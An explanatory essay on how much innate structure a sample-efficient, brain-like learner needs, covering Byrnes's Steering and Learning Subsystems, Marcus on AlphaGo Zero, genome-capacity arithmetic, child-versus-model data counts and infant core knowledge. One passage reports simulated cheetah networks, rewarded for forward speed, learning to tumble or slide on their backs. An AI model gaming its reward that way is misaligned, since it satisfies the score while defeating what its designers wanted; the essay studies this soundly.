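# How much innate structure a sample-efficient, brain-like learner needs, and who specifies it

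## What counts as innate structure, and what makes a learner sample-efficient?

Sample efficiency measures how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of ability. Within a few years of ordinary life, human children learn to recognise objects, walk, talk and anticipate what other people will do, while most machine-learning systems need far more data to reach comparable ability. Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about why. Children may start life with knowledge about the world. They may start with drives that direct their attention to the useful parts of experience and make the right things rewarding. Or the brain may run a learning algorithm that gets more out of each experience than present machines do. These explanations are compatible, and much of the dispute is about how much each contributes.

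Plato and Locke took opposite sides in this dispute. It now matters to engineers too, because some of them may try to build brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns and thinks by principles similar to the human brain's. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues that the brain contains something like a scoring rule for experience, which marks pain as bad and eating when hungry as good, and that every human desire traces back to that rule directly or indirectly. Evolution produced the rule in animals. In a brain-like AGI, programmers would have to write it into the source code, and Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows what it should be.

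### Four kinds of innate structure

People who argue about innateness often mean different things by "innate". Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, cites a count of more than two dozen scientific senses and adopts one, "acquired independently of learning". Ritchie, in *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?*, defends much the same definition against philosophers who find it too thin. One of their counterexamples is an imaginary pill that gives people who take it a command of Latin. That Latin isn't learned, yet few people would call it innate. Ritchie replies that the definition is only meant to separate what a child brings to learning from what learning produces, and that the pill is irrelevant to that distinction.

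On this definition, innate structure is everything a learner has before its own experience. It includes learning machinery, knowledge, drives and reflexes.

Learning machinery is the set of learning rules, architecture and settings that turns experience into ability. In a brain, the rules determine when a connection between two neurons strengthens or weakens, the architecture is the large-scale wiring diagram, and the settings include how fast each region learns and at what age. This machinery can be general or specialised. Marcus counts Noam Chomsky's proposed "language acquisition device" as learning machinery because it is a mechanism for learning a language.

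Innate knowledge is about something in the world. The usual example is the expectation that an object still exists when hidden. Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, describes the developmental psychologist Susan Carey's view that infants have the concept of such an object without having learned it, and also know that objects move along continuous paths. The line between knowledge and machinery is not always sharp. Colombo (2017), in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*, describes Chomsky's universal grammar as a body of knowledge about grammatical principles, so one theory of language can fall into both categories.

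An innate drive, also called a primary reward, is built-in circuitry that makes some things rewarding, aversive or attention-catching. Hunger is a clear example, and curiosity and newborns' attention to faces are likely ones. Drives differ from explicit goals, such as wanting to get out of debt, an example from Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026). People have to learn what debt is, so this goal must come from drives combined with a great deal of learned content.

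A reflex connects a built-in trigger to a built-in response, with no need for reward. For example, people get goosebumps when they are cold. A mouse runs away when a dark shape expands in the upper part of its visual field, because such a shape is often an incoming bird. Unlearned behaviour can also be far more elaborate, such as a spider spinning a web.

A single circuit may serve more than one of these functions. In Byrnes's sketch, when an animal is undernourished, the same system makes it feel hungry, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduces fertility and growth. The reward is part of a drive, and the changes to fertility and growth are closer to a reflex.

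These distinctions also help clarify the debate between nativists and empiricists. Colombo and Ritchie both point out that the two camps agree that some innate structure exists, since something has to explain why children learn about the world and rocks do not. They disagree about its character, with empiricists positing a few general-purpose learning mechanisms and nativists positing many mechanisms or bodies of knowledge, each specialised for a domain such as faces, number or language. This definition of empiricism allows for strong drives and a long list of reflexes.

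### Reinforcement learning, reward functions and world models

Byrnes takes his vocabulary for drives from reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning how to act. In the basic setup described in Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent takes an action, receives an observation from the environment, updates its internal state, and chooses again using a rule called its policy. A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step, and the agent adjusts its policy to raise the expected total.

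That total usually gives less weight to later rewards. Murphy writes the return from time t as

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the shorter route scores higher. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The return an agent can expect from a given situation is the value of that situation, and many agents learn to estimate values so that they can connect an action now with a reward much later.

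An image classifier's trainers supply the right answer for every example. A language model in its initial training learns by predicting text. A reinforcement learner receives a score rather than the right answer, and its own actions affect which data it gets next. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) ties data efficiency to what information an agent seeks, how it seeks it and what it retains.

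The reward function shapes what the agent comes to pursue. Byrnes illustrates this in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) with MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. If programmers always set its reward to zero, MuZero would produce random outputs forever. The same learning algorithm can become good at chess or Go, depending on the reward signal and the data it receives.

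A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen, including what would follow from an action. A model-based agent can use one to predict the consequences of possible actions before it acts, while a model-free agent learns directly from trial and error which actions lead to reward. *Quantifying Multimodality in World Models* (2021) notes that a learned model can improve sample efficiency. For example, if an agent finds a door locked and its model includes a map of the building, it can work out that every route through that door is closed, whereas a model-free agent may have to fail on each route separately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists Richard Sutton's 1991 Dyna system as an influential early case of the model-based approach. Byrnes believes that the human brain runs a variety of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented in software.

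### Inductive bias

Data alone do not settle what a learner should conclude from them. The numbers 2, 4, 8 fit both a rule that each number doubles, which predicts 16 next, and a rule that the gaps grow by two, which predicts 14. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some generalisations over others that fit the same data.

Every learner has a bias. Under the No Free Lunch theorem, a 1990s result that Marcus cites, any two learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. An algorithm beats chance only on problems that suit its bias, so the useful question about a child or a machine is which biases it has and where they came from.

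In Colombo's example from vision, a picture of a disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could show a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. People tend to see a bump, as if they assumed that light comes from overhead. Bayesian models express such an assumption as a prior, the probability a learner gives to a hypothesis before seeing the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability of hypothesis h after data d is proportional to P(d|h) × P(h), which is how well the hypothesis predicts the data multiplied by its prior. Here both hypotheses predict the picture equally well, so only their priors affect which is more probable. An observer who gives overhead light a probability of 0.9, and considers bumps as common as dents, will be 90% confident of seeing a bump.

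Many psychologists have treated the assumption that light comes from above as innate. Hershberger reared chickens in cages lit from below, and the birds still behaved as though the light came from above. But when Adams and colleagues let adults feel the shape of objects that appeared to be lit from the side, the adults' assumption shifted towards the side, and the shift carried over to a different task. Other studies found that the assumption changes during childhood. Colombo concludes that the assumption is not rigid and that a general-purpose learning mechanism, exposed to ordinary daylight, could produce it.

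That conclusion is reasonable for humans, but the experiment on adults is only weak evidence for it, because later experience could also change an assumption that people are born with. Hershberger tested the origin of the bias more directly by controlling what the animals saw as they grew up, but only in chickens.

### Learning from scratch and the two subsystems

Byrnes uses "learning from scratch" for a system that has innate learning machinery but whose outputs are useless until it has learned. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2022, revised 2026), he gives the examples of a neural network that starts with random connection strengths, and so gives random answers before training, and an empty flash drive, which has nothing to retrieve until someone writes to it. The term by itself implies nothing about sample efficiency, because it covers a flash drive, which can't generalise to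 new cases, as well as a network that can do so once trained.

A system that learns from scratch still has innate structure. According to Byrnes, its designer or genome may specify rules for changing connections, rules for producing outputs, a wiring diagram, and settings such as learning rates that vary by region and age. This structure can be complex. Byrnes would say the cortex learns from scratch even if 50,000 parts of it each ran a different learning algorithm.

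The phrase does not exclude a strong inductive bias either. A convolutional network, a standard design for image recognition, applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image, so it favours patterns that involve neighbouring pixels and mean the same thing wherever they occur. But it is still useless before training, when its connection strengths are random.

Byrnes hypothesizes that more than 90% of the brain by volume learns from scratch. He calls this part the Learning Subsystem. It includes the cortex and the striatum (a deep structure involved in choosing actions), which together make up about 80% of the human brain, and the cerebellum, which makes up about 10%. The remainder, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Genes specify its circuits, which work from birth. These circuits run reflexes and send the Learning Subsystem the rewards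 and other signals that train it.

On this view, a squirrel's cortex and a human's run broadly similar algorithms and learn different things largely because their Steering Subsystems reward different things. In Byrnes's deliberately oversimplified example, the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn and the human's rewards high social status. The training signals may be more varied than a single reward. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk essay that adopts Byrnes's division, revives a 2016 proposal that evolution built many specialised scoring rules, which might train different parts of the cortex. Many evolutionary psychologists would dispute the claim that the cortex starts without useful content.

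Byrnes explains how a skill can be both learned from scratch and innate with an imaginary bird. Its brainstem can recognize a good song but does not encode how to produce one. The young bird tries out sounds, and the brainstem scores each attempt. The score serves as a reward, so sounds that score well become more frequent. After enough trial and error, the bird sings properly. It learned the skill from scratch and without a tutor, yet the song is innate in the ordinary biological sense because the genes supplied the standard that the song had to meet. The genes hold a good deal of information about song, but that information is used only to judge singing, so the bird cannot sing on the day it hatches.

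The example has some basis in fact. Byrnes cites 2016 work by Gadagkar, which found that certain dopamine neurons in songbirds send what look like rewards for song quality to the brain's vocal motor system. Byrnes does not know how a real bird computes the score, and the bird may need to hear adults sing first. Male brown-headed cowbirds, which Ritchie discusses, develop their species' song without hearing another male, but females' reactions influence it.

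The Steering Subsystem can change with experience too. One circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive if it keeps winning fights. Byrnes compares this to a counter in a computer program, because the circuit adjusts one or a few quantities in a way fixed in advance. A learning-from-scratch system may adjust millions of quantities, and its final state depends on what it has encountered.

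A commenter on Byrnes's post raised a harder problem by asking when a brain starts. Candidates included the formation of the neural tube, the first synapses, and birth. Byrnes grants that "useless at birth" is a simplification, because a fetus can already learn from sounds, from signals inside its body, and perhaps from spontaneous waves of activity in the retina. He proposes a different test. Suppose programmers someday write code that does the useful things the cortex does, and for the same reasons. Could that code look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm? The test makes the idea clearer, but nobody can run it yet.

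### Built-in machinery in systems that learn "from nothing"

In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself. The company's researchers wrote that it had started *tabula rasa*, with no knowledge beyond the basic rules. Marcus examined the design and found that the programmers had built in a good deal of structure. They had supplied the rules and the board layout, as well as Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure for exploring possible moves and replies that the program did not learn from its games. They had also supplied convolutional layers suited to patterns that recur across the board, and a sampling method that exploited the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected. DeepMind's engineers left that sampling method out when they turned to chess, which lacks the symmetry, and human knowledge of the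 two games presumably guided their choice.

Marcus contrasts these programs with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari games, which received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, and had no tree search. He infers that the Go program was strong partly because of its extra structure. To infer this, he had to assume that the Atari system would have failed at Go, which he could not check. Later work partly supports him. DeepMind kept the tree search in MuZero, but MuZero learned its own model of each game from play, so the search turned out not to need the rules built in.

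Marcus claims more broadly that virtually every AI system contains innate machinery that its builders do not call innate. Someone chooses a network's number of layers, what its inputs and outputs represent, its learning rule and its learning rate. Marcus writes cognition as a function f(a, r, k, e), where a is innate algorithms, r is innate representational formats, k is innate knowledge and e is experience. A true blank slate would set r and k to zero and a close to zero. In the terms used above, the algorithms and formats are learning machinery.

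Marcus's function has no separate term for drives, but AlphaGo Zero had the equivalent of one, because its programmers rewarded it for winning. Go has an unambiguous winner, so they could write that reward easily, and it is easy to overlook as innate structure.

### An accounting formula

A simple formula shows how the different ingredients can stand in for one another. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its terms for a real child:

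experiences needed ≈ (K − P) / (q × e)

An ability requires K bits of information, and the learner starts with P of them. A fraction q of the learner's experiences is relevant to the ability, and the learner extracts e bits from each relevant experience.

The top line has a counterpart in information theory. Lu and colleagues measure an agent's uncertainty about its environment as the expected number of bits needed to identify that environment, and treat learning as reducing that number. If an agent will face one of 1,024 equally likely video games, it needs 10 bits to identify the game. A designer who narrows the field to 32 games in advance has supplied 5 of those 10 bits.

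Suppose an ability has K = 1000 and a learner starts with none of it (P = 0). Suppose also that one experience in ten is relevant (q = 0.1) and that each relevant one yields half a bit (e = 0.5). The average experience then yields 0.05 bits, so the learner needs 20,000 experiences.

| Learner | P | q | e | Experiences needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 20,000 |
| Half the information supplied at the start | 500 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10,000 |
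| Twice as many relevant experiences | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10,000 |
| Twice as much extracted from each | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| All three changes together | 500 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2,500 |

Three different changes produce the same reduction in the experience a learner needs. If one learner needed 10,000 experiences and another needed 20,000, we can't tell from those numbers alone which change was responsible. Fast learning by itself is therefore not evidence for or against innate knowledge.

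As a first approximation, innate knowledge raises P, drives raise q by directing attention, and better learning machinery raises e. Convolution is machinery, but it also substitutes for some knowledge, because the network need not learn separately that a cat on the left of a picture resembles a cat on the right. Knowledge can also raise e, because a child who understands most of the words in a sentence can learn more about the remaining one. Parents can raise q, independently of the child's genes, by naming whatever the child is looking at. The formula also treats e as constant, but the hundredth toss of a coin reveals less about whether the coin is fair than the first few did. When P equals K, as with a reflex, the learner needs no experience.

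In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that engineers can raise an AI system's skill at a task by building in prior knowledge or adding training data, without necessarily improving its ability to handle anything new. His example of adding training data is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet concludes that a test of intelligence must control for priors, experience and the difficulty of the required generalisation.

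Experiments on children and animals should also change one term and hold the others fixed. A researcher can isolate P by testing an animal before it has had any relevant experience. A researcher can isolate e by giving two learners identical experience, for instance by training a model on video from a camera on a child's head. But the child chose where to look, so the recording reflects the child's drives, and the model benefits from them without having any. Isolating q would mean keeping the learner and its starting knowledge the same and changing what it attends to or finds rewarding, which is straightforward in a machine but rarely possible in an infant.

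## How much does a child learn from, and how much could genes supply?

Nobody can fill in the accounting formula for a real child, but two of the quantities behind it are fairly easy to estimate: how much a child sees and hears, and how much information a genome could hold.

### Counting words

Recordings from cameras on young children's heads suggest that a child hears about 14 million words a year, or 42 million by the age of three. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 697 utterances an hour in 2,441 hours of video from BabyView, the largest collection of such recordings. It assumes 4,000 waking hours a year, or 11 a day, which gives 2.8 million utterances a year. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of five words per utterance in an earlier release of BabyView.

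That count is probably too high, because it includes the child's own speech, most of the recordings come from inside the home, and families may talk more than usual when the camera is on. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million words a month, with 30 to 40 million by age three as a rough upper bound. At the low end, a three-year-old has heard fewer than 4 million words.

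Language models train on far more words than a child hears. According to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, the Chinese company Z.ai trained its 2026 model GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, that is about 21 trillion words, or 500,000 times the 42 million words. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives broader ranges of 10⁷ to 10⁸ words for a child in early development and 10¹² to 10¹³ for many language models, so a model could train on anywhere from ten thousand to a million times as many words as a child hears.

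These ratios do not measure sample efficiency, because the two learners end up with different abilities. GLM-5 can write software and a three-year-old can't.

### Counting visual bits

A child can receive more data than the model if everything the child sees counts as training data. By age three, a child has been awake for about 12,000 hours, or 43 million seconds. The eyes pass on roughly a million bits a second, but the number depends heavily on where along the visual pathway one measures it. For the model, each token is assumed to carry 17 bits, enough to pick one out of a vocabulary of 131,000. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical one-megapixel camera that records 30 frames a second at 24 bits a pixel.

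| What is counted | Child by age three | GLM-5 | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 42 million | 21 trillion | Model, by 500,000 times |
| Bits, with vision at 1 million a second | 43 trillion | 485 trillion | Model, by 11 times |
| Bits, with vision at 20 million a second | 860 trillion | 485 trillion | Child, by 1.8 times |
| Bits, as uncompressed video | 31,000 trillion | 485 trillion | Child, by 64 times |

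In the last two rows, children have the larger training set, and their efficiency no longer looks remarkable. But a raw count doesn't measure how repetitive the data are. A baby who faces the same kitchen wall for an hour receives billions of bits and learns little from most of them. Text is much denser, because people chose what they thought was worth writing down.

The count also doesn't measure how relevant the data is. Frank and colleagues estimate that only about 10 to 16% of the utterances in BabyView refer to something visible at that moment, so most of the video doesn't directly help a child learn the meanings of the words that accompany it. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, later wrote books, so a person can master language without years of visual input.

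Still, a child learns about objects and space by looking, while a model trained only on text has to infer all of that from descriptions, so it makes more sense to compare the child's visual experience with that of a model trained on images. One image-recognition network that Frank and colleagues used was trained on about 1.7 billion internet pictures. At one frame a second, a three-year-old has seen 43 million frames, about a fortieth as many, and those frames resemble one another far more than internet pictures do. The child still gets less visual data than the network, but this gap is much smaller than the gap in words.

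In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador cites a system for answering questions about pictures that trained on more than 10 million questions labelled with their answers. To get that many, a child would have to ask a question every second or two, all day, for a year. Zador concludes that children can't rely mainly on labelled examples, so they must learn a great deal from unlabelled experience or start with a lot of innate structure.

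### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, which requires two bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Zador compares this to about an hour of streaming video. The share available for the brain must be smaller, since the genome also encodes the rest of the body.

Zador assumes the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, for a total of 10¹⁴. Identifying the neuron at the far end of one synapse takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. Listing every connection this way would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, even without recording their strengths. That is about 600,000 times what the whole genome can hold.

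A small enough animal's genome has room to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and its wiring is largely the same from one individual to the next. A table of every possible connection would have 302², or about 91,000, entries. The worm's genome can hold some 200 million bits, far more than the table needs.

In larger animals, genes have to specify the brain's wiring through rules. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size from a single instruction. Other rules can depend on cell type, so that a growing nerve fibre connects only to cells with certain molecules on their surface. A rule can also apply repeatedly, and researchers have long speculated that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit. In each case, the amount of information needed depends on the complexity of the rule, not on the number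 of synapses it produces.

The genome could list every connection in some small circuits. A circuit of 1,000 neurons with 100 connections each has 100,000 connections. At 10 bits per connection, the list would take a million bits, less than 0.02% of the genome's capacity. Development probably does not work from such a list, but by this estimate the genome has ample room to specify a detector for looming shapes or a circuit that turns hunger into reward.

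People have drawn opposite conclusions from this arithmetic. Some take it as proof that the brain must be close to a blank slate, because nearly all the information in its synapses must come from outside the genes. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that species with tighter genetic limits relative to their brains should rely more on learning after birth. Zador uses the same arithmetic to argue that most animal behaviour is innate. These positions conflict less than they seem to. The genome is too small to list a person's synapses, but innate knowledge does not need such a list, and a few megabytes could specify a great deal.

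### Zador's case for innate behaviour

Zador's main evidence is how little time animals have to learn. A squirrel can jump between trees within months of birth, a colt can walk within hours, and a spider hatches ready to hunt. He doubts that even a much better learning algorithm than any now known could produce these skills from so little experience. He also points to deer mice, whose species dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. Pups raised by foster mothers of another species grew up to dig like their biological parents.

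He also argues from natural selection. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while another starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. If they end up equally good, selection should favor the first, because more of its young survive that month. Learning is an advantage when the environment changes too quickly for genes to adapt, or when it leads to a higher final level of performance. An animal that eats fruit might evolve a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

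The selection argument is strongest for behaviour that every member of a species needs early and in much the same form. It is weaker for humans, whom Zador himself calls an outlier because we have an unusually long period of immaturity. It gives little reason to expect innate knowledge of anything that children can safely take ten years to learn.

He calls the limit on what genes can pass on the "genomic bottleneck" and thinks it may be useful. A genome too small to store every detail of a solution has to store something more general, which may work better in new conditions. He notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so people could have evolved a larger one. This is weak evidence that the limit is useful, however, because lungfish don't seem to be any smarter for having a larger genome, and genome size may have little to do with how much brain wiring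 the genome specifies.

### Compressing a network's starting connections

Zador and three colleagues later built a version of the bottleneck in software (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). A large network performs a task, and a much smaller one represents the genome. Every neuron in the large network has a short binary label, which stands for the molecular tags on a real cell. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Applying it to every pair generates the large network's connections.

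The researchers began with random connections and trained the large network briefly on its task. They trained the small network to reproduce the connection strengths that resulted, used its output as a new starting point for the large one, and repeated the cycle, 500 times in the first experiment. They express the goal as minimising

J = E₀ + γH

where E₀ is the large network's error before it has had any training of its own, H is the amount of information in the small network, and γ sets how heavily that information counts. In practice they chose a size for the small network and then minimised the error.

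| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

A network with random connections gets about 10% on either task. In the second row, 613 numbers replace 636,010. On the video game BeamRider, the large network played almost as well as a trained one from its first game, even after the researchers compressed it about 3,500-fold. As a control, they shuffled the generated connection strengths for the digit task. Accuracy dropped to chance, so the skill depended on which neurons had the strong connections, not just on how many there were.

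The compressed networks started out more accurate on the photographs than random networks, but once a random network reached the same accuracy, it improved at the same rate. In the accounting formula, the bottleneck raised P, the information a learner starts with, but did not change e, the information it extracts from each experience.

Results on new tasks were mixed. A network that started with compressed knowledge of digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random connections, as if it had to unlearn the digits first. But compressed starting connections from the photographs cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying every connection directly gave the same benefit but required 92 times as many numbers. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50%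 accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the direct copy. The early layers detect features that many pictures share, and compression seems to have kept those features and dropped some of the detail.

Compression also changed how a simulated cheetah ran. Uncompressed networks rewarded for forward speed often learned to make the cheetah tumble or slide on its back. With networks compressed only 4.9-fold, it ran normally.

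*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) later found a similar simplifying effect in a network that gained new modules as it took on more tasks. When the modules learned their connections directly, the newest ones were much harder to compress than the others. Connections that came through a bottleneck stayed simple in every module.

These experiments show that a short description can hold a working skill, but not that real genomes hold many such skills. Compression of 1,000 times is still far below the 600,000 times that a human brain would need, although Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the smallest workable "genome" grows much more slowly than the network it describes. Their method also copies what each generation has learned into the genome of the next, which they acknowledge natural evolution cannot do.

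### Learning to drive

The time-since-birth argument does not apply to adults, who also seem to learn quickly. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the popular example of driving. The human brain's design is 100,000 years older than the car, yet a person can learn to drive with minimal instruction and a week of practice, while getting an AI to drive took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. He argues from this contrast that people have a general ability that AI systems still lack.

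Readers of the post replied that a teenage learner driver has already spent more than a dozen years moving around, judging distances and watching other people drive. Driving is also easier to learn because engineers and governments have spent over a century adjusting cars, signs, markings and traffic rules to suit human eyes and reactions. Early motorists, who had none of this, did things that would now get a driverless car withdrawn. One reader pointed out that a newcomer to Britain who speaks neither English nor Welsh can't pass the theory test there, for reasons unrelated to how that person's brain learns.

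The reply is persuasive. Byrnes's two figures also measure different things, since the $5 billion paid for inventing a self-driving system, while the week covers only the last part of a human driver's learning. The week of practice is good evidence that people can reuse what they know in a new setting, but poor evidence about how much experience the underlying algorithm needs, because everyone who learns to drive already has years of other experience.

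### A video game without familiar cues

Researchers can, however, make some of an adult's knowledge useless and see what happens. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then made versions with different graphics but the same underlying structure, so the shortest solution never changed. For each version, they recruited 120 new players online and told them to finish as fast as possible using the arrow keys, without explaining the goal.

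| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among identical decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space that resembles platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
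| All of these visual cues hidden | about 20 | about 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went for the key before the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. When all the cues were gone, players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the layout. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

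Harder-looking graphics might have slowed down any learner, so the researchers also tested a reinforcement learning agent that received a bonus for curiosity. The full game was too difficult for it, so they used a smaller one. There the agent needed about 4 million actions, and hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the walkable surfaces made no significant difference. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which has a built-in bias towards visual similarity.

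So a large part of the players' speed, but not all of it, came from what they already knew. In an easier version of the game, people made about 3,000 key presses a minute. At that rate, 20 minutes is some 60,000 actions, still far fewer than the agent's 4 million on a simpler problem. Part of the remaining gap reflects knowledge that the experiment did not remove. Players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a figure left, and that games have goals. When the researchers turned gravity sideways or reversed the keys, either change alone raised the time to about 3 minutes. The rest of the gap may be due to a better algorithm in people, or just to the limits of a 2018 agent.

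Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 players saw a princess, assumed that she was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much as the players.

None of this shows that the knowledge was innate, and some of it, such as the fact that keys open doors, has to be learned. Dubey and colleagues observe that the most useful cues in their game correspond to the abilities that appear earliest in infancy, starting with dividing a scene into objects at around two months. But the match is loose, and they noticed it afterwards.

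Knowledge gained in childhood could make later learning faster in the same way. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank suggests that older children use the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. He also points out that memory and processing speed improve with age, which may also speed up learning.

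### Evolution as pretraining or as search

AI researchers often compare evolution to part of building a model, but they disagree about which part. Evolution might be like pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which a language model learns most of what it knows. Childhood would then make final adjustments to a mind that already has much of its content. Or evolution might be like the engineers' work, a long search for a good learning algorithm and a set of drives. Each individual would then learn almost everything else.

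Zador describes learning within a lifetime as an inner loop nested inside the outer loop of evolution. He says that what engineers call supervised learning could just as well be called "supervised evolution", because it has to do the work of both loops. He expects evolution to produce both innate behaviour and biases that make certain things easy to learn.

The size of the genome is evidence against taking the comparison between evolution and pretraining literally. Pretraining passes on the strength of every connection. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, which would fill about 1,500 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 1,900 times the most a human genome could hold. Evolution had far more data than any company has, but the genome can pass very little of the result to a newborn. Evolution may have supplied the content of compact circuits, such as those for burrowing, but only the learning rules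 for large areas such as the cortex. Byrnes's division of the brain into a Steering Subsystem and a Learning Subsystem is essentially this combination.

The two comparisons also lead to different predictions. If evolution mostly supplied content, people should learn quickly in areas that mattered to their ancestors and slowly elsewhere. If it supplied a good general learning algorithm, they should learn new kinds of things quickly too. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and now at Safe Superintelligence, made this argument in November 2025 in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He accepts that evolution may have given people a great deal for vision, hearing and movement. He says that at five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive, despite having spent most of his time at home. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared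 anyone for them, so he takes people's ability to learn them as a sign of "better machine learning, period".

Sutskever agrees that models already outperform the average person at mathematics and coding, but claims that people are better at *learning* them. He does not expect more data alone to close this gap. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements, but "something important" will still be missing. He has ideas about what it is but declined to discuss them.

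His argument rules out an evolved knowledge of algebra, but not older abilities, such as a sense of quantity or space, that people can put to new uses. Students also start programming after many years of language and schooling, just as learner drivers start driving after years of looking and moving. To show that the human learning algorithm itself is better, someone would have to compare a person and a machine with the same earlier experience.

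Patel asked whether pretraining was more like childhood or evolution. Sutskever saw similarities with both but thought evolution might have an advantage because of emotions. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever inferred that evolution hardcoded something that lets people judge how well they are doing long before the final outcome. He thought emotions might be simple enough for researchers to map out in a form people can understand, but he wasn't sure whether a model could get an equivalent from pretraining.

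## What do newborns know before they could have learned it?

Adults bring years of experience to anything they learn, so researchers study infants and newly hatched animals to find out what evolution supplied. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes recommends asking whether an ability that appears early in life is real or the result of a badly run or misinterpreted experiment, and whether the infant could have learned it already. By his estimate, a three-month-old has had 4 million waking seconds to learn from, and a newborn may have started learning in the womb.

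It is hard to tell what infants know, because they can do so little. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget found that babies under about eight months don't search for hidden objects, and concluded that they don't yet know the objects still exist. But a baby might know where a toy is and still be unable to organise a search for it. Later researchers therefore looked for simpler signs of what infants expect.

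### Core knowledge

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke thinks that children learn quickly because they start with at least six systems of "core knowledge", which capture basic properties of the things they will learn about. In *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024), she lists systems for objects, places, number, geometry, agents (things that act towards goals) and social beings (things that share experiences and form relationships). The object system, for example, treats both a car and a grape as solid and as moving along continuous paths.

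According to Spelke, these systems work from birth and throughout life, and many other animals share them. They are automatic and unconscious, like perception, but they concern things that nobody can perceive directly, such as the solidity of an object one hasn't touched. Spelke favours a proposal by Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum that the object system resembles a physics engine, the part of a video game that calculates where each object will be a moment later. An infant whose brain did something similar could predict where a hidden object was.

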